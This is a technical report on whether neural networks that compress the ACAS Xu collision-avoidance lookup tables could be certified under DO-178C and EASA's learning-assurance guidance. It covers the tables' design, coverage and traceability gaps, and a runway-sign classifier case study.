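# Certifying neural networks that replace collision-avoidance lookup tables

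## The collision-avoidance tables and why engineers wanted to replace them

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems that track nearby aircraft and, when one becomes a threat, issue an instruction such as to turn or climb. Its designers intend it to replace TCAS II, the system on today's airliners, whose fixed rules date essentially from the 1980s. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table that engineers compute in advance, which stores a score for each possible instruction in each possible situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the instruction with the best score.

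The tables in the version for large uncrewed aircraft take up several gigabytes, too much for the computers that many aircraft already carry. Since 2016, researchers have tried to replace them with small neural networks. Such a network is about a thousandth of the table's size but only approximates it, and the rules for approving airborne software were developed around programs that people write line by line. Certification specialists have since been working out what evidence would show an aviation authority that the network is safe enough. The networks remain research prototypes, and no authority has certified one.

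Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection in the air, used only when two earlier layers involving air traffic control have failed (AIN, *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, 2026). TCAS II works well enough that replacing it was not urgent, but it also raises alarms about aircraft that pose no danger. The Air Current, an aviation news service, cites FAA figures that only 65% of pilots comply with an instruction to climb and 70% with one to descend. There is no definitive explanation, but studies suggest that pilots respond more readily when they hear fewer false alarms. The Air Current also reports that ACAS X on airplanes cuts nuisance alerts by 65% and the risk of a midair collision by 20%.

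### How engineers compute the costs

The designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. The model has states (where the aircraft are and how they are moving), actions (the instructions the unit can issue, called advisories), a probability for each possible next state after each action, and penalties. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The probabilities allow for an intruder that turns without warning. The penalties reflect the designers' priorities. There is a heavy penalty for a near mid-air collision, the event the system must prevent, which the standards define by a minimum horizontal and vertical separation. Advisories that disrupt a flight have lighter penalties.

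Dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action in every state. Write C(s, a) for the expected total cost of issuing advisory a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. These costs satisfy

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum runs over all advisories a′ open in s′. A computer on the ground solves this equation for every state, and the aircraft carries only the results. The heavy calculation is over before take-off. In flight the unit has five numbers to compare. It is worth noticing, because press accounts get it wrong, that this calculation involves no training on examples. It is optimisation against a model that engineers have written down.

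Aircraft sensors are imperfect, so an aircraft's exact situation is always uncertain. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, handles this uncertainty. A filter turns the sensor readings into a few possible states, each with a weight. The unit looks up the cost of each advisory in each state, averages the costs by weight and picks the advisory with the lowest average. If two states have weights of 70% and 30%, an advisory's average cost is 0.7 times its cost in the first state plus 0.3 times its cost in the second.

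### Seven variables and five advisories

The tables that people have tried to replace are the ones for horizontal manoeuvres in ACAS Xu. Each state in them combines seven variables:

- ρ, the distance from the aircraft carrying the unit (the "ownship") to the intruder;
- θ, the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading;
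- v_own, the speed of the ownship;
- v_int, the speed of the intruder;
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation;
- a_prev, the previous advisory.

The first five describe the encounter as seen on a flat map. The sixth, τ, accounts for the vertical dimension without storing altitudes. A τ of zero means the aircraft are already at conflicting heights, and a large τ means there is time before their heights conflict. The seventh lets the table favour consistency, so that a pilot who has just started a left turn is not told to turn right for a trivial gain.

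There are five advisories. Clear of conflict means no avoiding manoeuvre is needed. Weak left and weak right mean a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right mean a turn at 3.0 degrees per second.

Papers differ in the sign they give the table's values. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes expected costs and chooses the advisory with the lowest cost. Julian and his co-authors (2018) describe scores and choose the advisory with the highest score. The first compression paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues), uses both conventions, maximising a score in its formula but referring to costs in its passage on training. The conventions are equivalent as long as values from one paper are not combined with the selection rule from another. This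 report uses costs and minimisation.

The table stores five costs per state, although the pilot hears only one advisory, because the unit uses the costs to compute the weighted average over possible states and to handle more than one intruder. The table covers only one intruder at a time, so when there are several, the unit looks up the costs for each and merges them, either by adding them or by taking the worst case. A replacement that gave only the winning advisory would be smaller, but it would fail in both of these uses. Boniol and colleagues accept this limit for their compressed version, which handles only a single intruder.

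Measured distances and speeds rarely fall exactly on a point of the table's grid, and accounts differ on what the unit does then. It may interpolate, blending the costs stored at the surrounding points, or it may use the costs of the nearest point unchanged. The difference matters when comparing a network with the table. Under the nearest-point rule, the advisory is the same throughout the cell around each grid point, so checking every grid point checks the whole table. Under interpolation, the advisory can change inside a cell, so checking the grid points may not be enough.

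The best evidence suggests that the lookup uses the nearest grid point instead of interpolating between points. Julian and colleagues state this in 2018, though their phrase "nearest-neighbor interpolation" may have caused some of the confusion. Boniol and colleagues say the same of the standard's own tables and cite the standard. Several of them work at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, which holds a licensed copy, but their account is still second-hand. The governing text is the second volume of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), which sets out the algorithms in the programming language Julia. The averaging over possible states can also be mistaken for interpolation because it combines costs from several entries, but it accounts for uncertainty in the measurements, not for the spacing of the grid.

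### Why the tables are too big

Boniol and colleagues give the grid of the standard's horizontal tables. There are 10 values of τ, 41 of distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds, so

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840

states, or about 90 million. The previous advisory is missing from this product because each of its five values has a table to itself. Five costs of two bytes each take 10 bytes per state, which makes about 0.9 GB per table and about 4.5 GB for all five. The files that Boniol and colleagues measured are slightly larger than this count, at 944 MB each.

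Other papers start from different table sizes, so their percentages and compression factors can be compared only when the baselines are known. The Stanford-led work of 2016 and 2018 used an earlier, coarser table with 120 million states across all previous advisories, against some 450 million in the standard's five tables. With five scores per state, that is 600 million numbers, or 2.4 GB at four bytes each, which is the "over 2GB" in those papers. The first paper also mentions 3.23 GB of uncompressed data on disk, and reports that an earlier version of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, had used two-byte numbers with no appreciable loss of performance. The choice of number format alone can therefore halve or double a baseline. The "hundreds of gigabytes" that some papers quote refers to the raw output of dynamic programming. Before anyone trained a network, engineers had already reduced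 that output by a factor of 180 by dropping states where the values vary smoothly. Multiplying 2.4 GB by 180 gives roughly 430 GB for the raw output.

Storing a few gigabytes is difficult on an aircraft, though easy on a phone, because getting new computer hardware approved for aircraft is slow and expensive. Developers therefore want something that runs on hardware already approved, as Julian and his co-authors explained in 2018. They knew of no formal storage limit for such equipment and judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. In 2026, Boniol and colleagues could not load the original tables onto small embedded boards. The table was slow even on a desktop computer, where lookups averaged 123 microseconds over ten million random states and the slowest took about 8 milliseconds.

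Engineers tried other ways to shrink the tables before turning to neural networks. For ACAS Xa, which gives only vertical advisories, they found that many states share identical scores and stored the repeated blocks once. This made the Xa tables small enough, but the horizontal tables of Xu are much larger. The 2016 paper describes a method called origami, which folds the table along its left-right symmetry and merges parts that are nearly alike. By 2018 the same group had concluded that origami could not shrink the table far enough without hurting performance. Decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, also fell short. Even at sizes up to 100 MB, their advisories differed from the table's in more than 6% of states.

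The network that Julian and colleagues settled on needs 2.4 MB. It is a feed-forward network, which means that numbers pass through it in one direction, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds a set of constants, the biases. Between layers every value z goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, a hidden layer with input x gives

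h = max(0, Wx + b)

and the last layer gives Wh + b without the maximum. Training means adjusting W and b in all layers until the outputs come close to the five stored scores. Because every step is either linear or a simple cut at zero, the network as a whole is a continuous function made of flat pieces. It takes the measured state directly, with no grid and no nearest point.

The design in wide use since then has 45 separate networks, one for each pairing of five previous advisories with nine values of τ. Each network takes the remaining five variables as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 units and gives five outputs. It has 300 weights and biases into the first hidden layer, 12,750 between the hidden layers and 255 into the output. The total is 13,305 numbers, or 53 KB at four bytes each, so all 45 networks take up 2.4 MB.

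### Who approves what

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates it in the European Union. Much of the technical detail comes from two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which publish matching documents under different numbers. Their minimum operational performance standards specify what a kind of equipment must do and how to test it. The standard for ACAS Xa is RTCA DO-385, or EUROCAE ED-256, and it also covers Xo, an extension for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. The standard for ACAS Xu is RTCA DO-386, or EUROCAE ED-275.

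The FAA adopts a standard through a technical standard order (TSO), which sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment. EASA issues European equivalents. A manufacturer must then show that its unit meets the order and obtain an authorisation, because the standard alone does not authorise it to sell the unit. Installing the unit in an aircraft requires a further approval, and operating rules determine which systems aircraft may or must carry in which airspace. Much of the confusion about ACAS X comes from mistaking an early step in this process for a late one.

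The standards fix the design of ACAS X to different degrees. According to EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023), the algorithm volume for Xa is general enough to let manufacturers choose their software language and hardware, provided the unit produces the intended output. EUROCAE specifies Xu "at the prescriptive algorithm level" and adds a suite of test encounters with expected results. An appendix offers four optional modifications, such as changing the altitude below which the unit stops issuing advisories. The test suite does not cover these modifications, and a manufacturer who uses one must supply its own safety case. Replacing the tables with a neural network is not one of the four, and a developer who tried it would presumably have to meet at least the same requirement.

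The Xu standard also requires compliance with DO-178C, the accepted standard for developing airborne software. DO-178C ties the amount of evidence required to a design assurance level, which depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The levels are A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no safety effect. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a set of FAA slides, classifies a wrong or missing ACAS Xa advisory as hazardous and a false one as major. Software that could cause a wrong or missing advisory without any warning to the crew must therefore meet Level B. Because pilots can also look out of the window and controllers are watching too, the FAA tolerates a higher probability of failure than Level B usually implies. It does not let applicants lower the severity classification on those grounds, though Maggard complains that some still try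 to.

Those slides concern aircraft with pilots on board. ACAS Xu flies on aircraft without onboard pilots, so part of the reason for the concession does not apply, and it is hard to see how the function could be assigned a level below B on those aircraft.

### What is certified in late 2026

| System | Meant for | Standard | FAA order | Certified commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | airliners and other fixed-wing aircraft | DO-385A / ED-256A, June 2023 | TSO-C219, February 2020 | none on record; one manufacturer expects use from 2035 to 2040 |
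| ACAS Xu | large uncrewed aircraft | DO-386 / ED-275, December 2020 | TSO-C211a and TSO-C212a, February 2026 | none on record; first planned for 2027 |
| ACAS Xr | helicopters and other rotorcraft | in preparation | TSO-C211b, planned | none; first planned for about 2029 |
| Neural version of any of these | research | none | none | none |

The forecasts come from ACSS, whose product manager spoke to AIN in June 2026. ACSS seems to be the only major avionics company building ACAS X equipment. The two orders for Xu cover detect-and-avoid systems and air-to-air radar. Unmanned Airspace quotes the head of Reliable Robotics, a developer of uncrewed aircraft, on the class of radar in those orders that supports ACAS Xu. RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026) lists the Xr standard as still in progress in June. It also shows that the FAA has yet to issue guidance on approving installations for even the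 finished standards, with target dates of April 2027 for Xa and June 2028 for Xu.

Bianco, however, claims in a spring 2026 column, *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, that ACAS X has been operational on commercial aircraft for years, that machine learning produced its logic, and that neural networks compress its tables on board. The column cites TSO-C219 and the international standard, both of which exist, but names no authorised product.

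The FAA's own record, however, shows that no manufacturer had even applied for certification under TSO-C219 three and a half years after the order took effect. Maggard's slides, dated 21 September 2023, state "No certifications granted or applied". The Air Current, writing after 2 March 2026, reports that the agency has yet to certify any commercial version. In June AIN found that ACAS Xa was approved for European airspace but not deployed. That approval was recent. When EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed it, European rules allowed only TCAS II version 7.1, so an aircraft with ACAS X instead could not have entered the airspace.

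American legislators also treat certification as still to come. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have a committee consider "an anticipated certification deadline for ACAS-Xa". The bill followed the collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reported on 17 November 2026 that the two chambers had agreed to require equipment that shows civilian pilots the aircraft around them. Provisions for the military were still open and the law had not passed. A mandate for ACAS X could bring the 2035 date forward.

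Whether machine learning produced the ACAS X tables depends partly on what the term means. Bianco accurately describes the method as a decision process under uncertainty, solved by dynamic programming, but then calls this machine learning "in plain terms". The Air Current also writes that machine learning produced the databases, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) carries a description of ACAS X as "informed by AI". Textbooks on artificial intelligence do cover dynamic programming. But certification specialists' problem with machine learning is that behaviour comes out of training data in a form nobody specified, and the ACAS X tables do not have that problem. Their costs follow from an explicit model, and anyone with the model and enough computing time could recalculate them.

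There is no such ambiguity about neural compression. The networks in the literature copy the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu, while the aircraft Bianco has in mind would carry ACAS Xa, whose smaller vertical tables needed only ordinary block compression. In the first paper on the idea, Julian and colleagues wrote of "significant certification concerns" that "may be addressed in the future". Ten years later, Boniol and colleagues still describe neural compression as a proposal. They do call the original tables "certified", as is common in this literature, and this probably adds to the confusion. The tables belong to a published standard, but no commercial unit containing them had an FAA certificate when The Air Current looked in 2026.

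## What DO-178C requires of software, and where a trained network does not fit

Nobody can test a flight program on every input it might meet, so DO-178C also governs how developers build the program, with objectives for each stage of the work. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the level assigned to the software. The activities DO-178C describes are only suggestions, as Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78*, and developers may propose others if the authority agrees. A developer with a neural network could therefore depart from the usual activities but would still have to meet the same objectives.

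### How the standard builds confidence

Development starts from system requirements, which come from engineers who have assessed the hazards of the whole system. Software developers refine these into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. For a collision-avoidance unit, one might be to issue the advisory with the lowest weighted cost. Low-level requirements add enough detail to write code from, such as how to find the nearest grid point for a measured distance. Programmers turn these into source code, which a compiler turns into the executable that runs on the aircraft.

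Reviewers check each of these products against the one before it. Developers also keep trace data, which link requirements, code and tests in both directions, so a reviewer can start from any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. Some requirements, known in DO-178C as derived requirements, have no parent because they arise from a design choice. Developers must report them to the people responsible for system safety.

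Testers then write tests from the requirements, not from the code. They use both normal and abnormal inputs, such as out-of-range values, to check whether the software is robust. Afterwards the developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

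The required coverage depends on the design assurance level. At Level C, every statement must run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, so every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program raises an alert when an intruder is near and closing. Two tests achieve decision coverage, one with an alert and one without. MC/DC requires three: near and closing, near but not closing, and closing but not near.

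| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | 33 | statement, decision, MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | 69 | 21 | statement, decision |
| C | major | 62 | 8 | statement |
| D | minor | 26 | 5 | none |
| E | no safety effect | 0 | 0 | none |

The counts come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that independence means an item is verified by someone who did not produce it. Holloway and Graydon's breakdown of the standard confirms the increases from Level C to Level B. It lists seven new objectives at Level B: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on verifiability, and one on decision coverage. It also lists thirteen objectives that need independence at Level B but not at Level C, which matches the rise from 8 to 21.

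In a report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon of NASA set out the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. Their two top-level claims are that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the executable satisfies the high-level requirements. Low-level requirements, source code and structural coverage belong to a supporting argument about how much confidence those claims deserve. Both claims might well be true of a trained network, but much of the usual evidence for them is missing.

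Replacing that evidence is harder because DO-178C seldom explains why a given set of objectives is enough, as Holloway and Graydon found. For example, a developer who proposes a substitute for structural coverage has little written guidance on how good the substitute must be.

### What a table satisfies and a network does not

Much of the literature on certifying neural networks concerns vision, where the first difficulty is writing the requirements. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, give the example of a runway detector. Nobody can describe in words every way a runway may look in different weather and light and through an imperfect sensor, so developers rely on millions of images to complete the description.

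Neural copies of the ACAS Xu tables largely avoid this problem because the reference table already serves as their specification. It can be restated as a testable high-level requirement that the network choose the table's advisory in every state. The difficulties begin at the level below the high-level requirements.

A trained network has no obvious low-level requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, propose treating the network as the low-level requirements, since its arithmetic is simple enough for a programmer to code from directly. The idea comes from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, in which engineers build an executable model and derive code from it. Under this proposal, the network must meet the objectives for low-level requirements, which apply at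 Levels A to C.

**Traceability.** Each entry in the reference table traces to the collision model and its penalties. A network's behaviour depends on thousands of weights that a training algorithm adjusted together. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to link particular weights to particular functions, and conclude that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives. Vidot and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that, without these links, developers cannot use traceability to show that they have implemented every requirement.

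**Accuracy and verifiability.** A reviewer can check a stored cost by recalculating it or comparing it with the published value, but cannot check a network weight this way. Developers can instead run the network on test data, much as DO-331 lets them simulate a model. Dmitriev and colleagues accept this testing as evidence for most of the objectives on low-level requirements, though it does not solve the problems of traceability and coverage.

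DO-178C also calls for a check on the accuracy of algorithms, "especially in the area of discontinuities". This is awkward for these networks because the table's costs jump at the edge of each grid cell, while a ReLU network is continuous. The network has to replace each jump with a slope, so its costs must be wrong somewhere near the edge. Whether the advisory is also wrong depends on how close the competing costs are.

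**Robustness.** Conventional testers divide the inputs into classes that the software should treat alike and test a few members of each class. Each cell of the lookup table is such a class, so one test represents the whole cell, and programmers specify what happens outside the grid. A network's output can change anywhere inside a cell, so a test at one point does not verify the output at nearby points. Outside the range of its training data, a ReLU network extends its outermost linear pieces. It therefore returns five ordinary-looking costs even for an impossible distance, unless other code rejects the input first.

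In ordinary software, an unintended function might be a debugging branch that someone forgot to remove. Trace data would expose it because no requirement leads to it, and structural coverage would expose it because no requirements-based test would run it. In a network, the equivalent is a region of states where the network chooses strong right and the table chooses strong left. This error comes from the same weights that give correct advisories elsewhere, not from extra code, so neither trace data nor structural coverage can find it.

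### How one test can cover all the code

The coverage problem is easiest to see in one of the 45 small networks from the previous section, with 300 hidden units and 13,305 parameters.

The code that runs a trained network is a few nested loops. The outer loop goes through the layers, the next through the units in a layer, and the innermost multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. In the hidden layers, the code then replaces any negative sum with zero.

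Running the network on a single encounter executes every statement. Every loop repeats and then ends, so its condition has been both true and false. The check for a negative sum runs 300 times, once for each hidden unit, and has both outcomes unless all 300 sums fall on the same side of zero. This one test achieves statement coverage and decision coverage, which is all the structural coverage that Level B requires. It also achieves MC/DC, because each decision contains only one condition.

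Replacing all 13,305 parameters with random numbers and repeating the test would almost certainly give complete coverage again, even though the advisories would be worthless. Coverage depends on the loops in the code, which nobody doubted. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment on other networks in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

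Researchers have proposed measures that count units instead of statements, for example by recording whether the tests have switched each unit on and off. This is more demanding than counting statements but still weak, because the units act in combination. With 300 hidden units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible patterns of on and off. A network with five inputs can produce only a fraction of these patterns, but that is still too many to test one by one.

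The lookup code for the reference table has the same weakness. A few tests can cover all of the code and leave the 450 million states in the five tables unchecked. Tables are still considered certifiable because DO-178C has separate rules for data.

### Whether weights count as data

DO-178C calls such data a parameter data item, meaning data that influences the behavior of software without being part of its executable code, such as a configuration table or database. DO-178C introduced this category, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) describes its requirements. The high-level requirements should describe how the software uses the data, how the data is structured, and each element's attributes and, when applicable, value. Developers must show that the file is correct and complete and that they have verified it. At Level B, both tasks require independence.

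The reference table fits these rules well. Its structure is the grid, each element is a two-byte number, and the ACAS Xu standard supplies the values. A file of weights looks much the same, since it is also a list of numbers that a computer loads alongside fixed code, and changing the numbers changes the behaviour. One could therefore argue that replacing the table with a network essentially just replaces one data file with a smaller one.

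Dmitriev and colleagues reject this argument. DO-178C lets developers verify a data file separately from the code only under certain conditions, one of which is that they can verify "all behavior of the Executable Object Code" resulting from the file. The group argues that this is possible for a small, simple set of parameters, but not for a large network that no one can interpret.

The rule about the value of each element is a deeper problem for networks. A stored cost is right or wrong whatever the other entries contain, and an error in it affects only the decisions that use that entry. By contrast, a weight has no correct value that a reviewer could look up, because different sets of weights can compute the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not the function, and each layer of 50 units can be arranged in 50! ways. Doubling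 the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out also leaves every output unchanged, because max(0, 2z) = 2 max(0, z), so there are infinitely many equivalent files.

A developer could copy the trained weights into the requirements and then confirm that the file matches. That check would catch a corrupted file but not a badly trained network.

It may still be possible to treat the weights of a collision-avoidance network as data. Dmitriev and colleagues argued against this with large networks in mind, such as those that process images. A collision-avoidance network has five inputs with known ranges, so a developer might hope to verify its behaviour as a whole even though no one can verify a single weight. An authority would have to accept this in place of checking each weight, and the developer would need a method that covers every input, which testing cannot do.

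### What proof and qualified tools could contribute

DO-178C has a supplement, DO-333, on formal methods, which establish properties of software by mathematical proof. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that a supplement adds, changes or removes objectives when developers use a particular technique. DO-333 allows proof to replace some reviews and tests, provided that the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true. Holloway and Graydon recount that researchers at the University of York and the company QinetiQ had studied whether evidence from proof could be at least as convincing as evidence from testing. The group that wrote DO-333 considered their results.

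Proof is attractive for a network because a single proof can cover a whole region of states. A test might show that the network advises "clear of conflict" for one distant intruder, while a proof could show that it does so for every intruder beyond a certain distance, at every angle and speed in the specified ranges. Such a proof would be evidence of robustness, and within that region it would rule out one kind of unintended function.

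A proof establishes only the property that someone has specified. The reference table supplies millions of exact properties to prove, but a runway detector may have none. Proof also doesn't make the weights traceable, and developers still have to test the executable on its target computer.

Proofs about networks come from software, which may itself have faults. DO-330, the standard for tool qualification, covers this risk. Qualifying a development or verification tool means showing that it is trustworthy enough for its purpose. Pothon notes that DO-330 is a separate document so that other industries can use it too. Developers need to qualify a tool when they rely on its output without checking it another way. The requirements depend on what the tool does and on the level of the airborne software, and they are stricter for tools that produce flight code than for tools that only check it.

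This suggests that a developer should focus on qualifying the proof tool rather than the training software. Training software is large, changes often and was not written to aviation standards. It does not need qualification if the developer fully verifies the finished network, because the verification would catch any errors it introduced. That verification depends on the proof tool, since a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the network. The proof tool is still complicated, but its task is exactly defined, which makes it a better candidate for qualification than a training program.

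### The gaps that the standards bodies listed in 2021

Industry and regulators had recognised the mismatch by 2020. In AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), a group that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA observed that existing assurance processes require explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the source code. The group expected the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation to be systems that stop learning before they enter service.

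SAE followed in April 2021 with a statement of concerns, *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which EUROCAE published in May as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems*. It analyzes gaps in the existing standards for systems, software and hardware. According to Warwick's Aviation Week report, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the statement concludes that those standards are not adequate for safety-critical AI and that the industry needs new means of compliance. The committee behind the statement has since been drafting one, ED-324/ARP6983.

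Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns. Existing standards do not provide for behaviour defined by data, or for the uncertainty that comes with it. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which ordinary verification is poor at finding. Designers and users may be unable to explain an output. A learned component's performance is usually expressed as a probability, which engineers must find a way to reconcile with systems designed to behave deterministically.

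These concerns do not apply equally to a network that copies the reference table. Training data are a smaller concern, because the table gives an exact answer at every grid point and the uncertainty lies between the points. Unintended behaviour, the difficulty of explanation and the problem of probabilities remain. The agreement rate is the share of table states in which the network gives the same answer as the table, whereas a safety assessment requires an estimate of how often the unit will fail in flight. Some states occur more often than others in real encounters, so a high agreement rate could conceal errors in the states that matter most.

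### The runway sign classifier

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) is the fullest attempt to meet the existing objectives with a network. The case study, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, describes three versions of a hypothetical system that uses a camera to find and classify airport signs while an aircraft taxis. The first reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, and needs only Level D. The second warns the crew and can apply the brakes if the aircraft is about to pass an important sign, and needs Level C. The third steers an autonomous aircraft and would need Level B or A.

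The researchers began with the pilot's aid. At Level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements and does not require structural coverage. The researchers treated the trained network as low-level requirements, which placed it in the part of the process that Level D leaves out. Written requirements and the training images served as high-level requirements, which people could review.

The researchers chose 500 images from a flight simulator, trained the network on 55% of them, tuned it on 15% and kept 30% for testing. They added about 50 real frames from online videos. The network had to find and classify at least 95% of the signs correctly, a threshold the researchers admit was arbitrary. At first it did worse on the test images than on the tuning images, which they traced to too little data for some conditions and to misplaced labels. After corrections, average precision on the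 simulated and real test images together exceeded 99%.

They concluded that a network can meet all the Level D objectives. The conclusion seems sound, although they tested on an ordinary computer and left out the steps they considered no different for a network. But it depends more on Level D than on networks, because Level D does not include the objectives that a network cannot meet.

For the braking version, the group needed a workaround for the missing evidence. It had outlined one in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022), and Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built it in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023). Two different networks process each image, and a conventional program, the safety monitor, compares their outputs. If the sign types differ, or if the boxes drawn around the sign overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid.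 The group argues that an error in a single network will then do no harm, so each network needs only Level D for the whole system to reach Level C.

The argument depends on the networks not making the same mistakes, so the researchers used different network designs, programming languages and developers, and trained the networks on images from different flight simulators. As a partial substitute for tracing weights, they traced data by tagging each image with the requirements it served, such as fog or a particular airport. Software then counted the images that covered each requirement. In one set of 552 images, 96 showed fog and only 48 showed snow.

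The analysis covered 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. The group met 14 directly and addressed four by testing the network model instead of the final executable. The other five included traceability, test coverage of the low-level requirements and statement coverage. For these, the group lacked the required evidence and used the architecture, with its two networks and monitor, to justify why the authority should accept its absence.

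It is uncertain how good a reason they are. The group set the monitor's threshold so that the system would give an output more than 95% of the time, which is a measure of availability. Safety depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, and the study does not report that rate. One of the networks scored 100% average precision on its test images, so there were few errors from which to estimate it.

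The researchers left the autonomous version for future work, along with better methods for checking data quality, robustness and unfamiliar inputs. Their use of two independent networks would also help less in that version. ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, can allow two independent components that share a function to be developed at one level below the function's own. Each network in a Level C function then drops to Level D, which omits the difficult objectives, but each network in a Level B function drops only to Level C, which includes them. European policy may not allow even the drop from Level C to Level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system.

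Later work has mostly addressed the lower software levels. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) limit their proposal to low-criticality systems. The closest practical counterpart to a neural ACAS Xu is a Level D function from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the FAA's instrument for settling novel questions case by case.

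The two-network design has another problem in collision avoidance. When the sign reader's networks disagree, the system can withhold its answer and leave the pilot to look at the sign. If a collision-avoidance unit withholds its answer during an encounter, it fails to issue an advisory, which the FAA classifies as a hazardous failure. Two networks trained on the same table would also be most likely to disagree near the boundaries between advisories, where the choice is close. A monitor for ACAS Xu would therefore need a trustworthy answer to use whenever it rejected the network's.

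## What EASA's learning-assurance guidance requires

A trained network cannot supply all the evidence that DO-178C requires, so EASA also wants evidence about how the network learned, which it calls learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, learning assurance consists of planned actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished network must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalise, which means performing well on inputs outside its training data. EASA has developed the idea through research reports, guidance and draft rules, none of which is law yet.

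### From research reports to draft rules

Learning assurance grew out of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning. From July 2019 to March 2020, they studied how a manufacturer could justify using neural networks in safety-critical aircraft systems. Their example was a camera system that guides landings. Their March 2020 report introduced the W-shaped development process that EASA still uses. A second project, which ended in May 2021, dealt with moving a network from the training computer to aircraft hardware. Neither report has legal force. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current edition of the second report, states that it creates no expectations about future certification.

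EASA turned these results into numbered objectives in a series of concept papers. Issue 01, from December 2021, covered systems that assist a human. Issue 02, from March 2024, added systems that share tasks with a human. EASA writes that Issue 02 "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and that following it does not guarantee an approval. However, EASA can set special conditions for an individual product when it has a novel feature that the general rules do not cover, and its AI roadmap confirms that it already applies the concept papers in this way. An applicant in such a project has to meet the objectives even though the concept papers are not binding.

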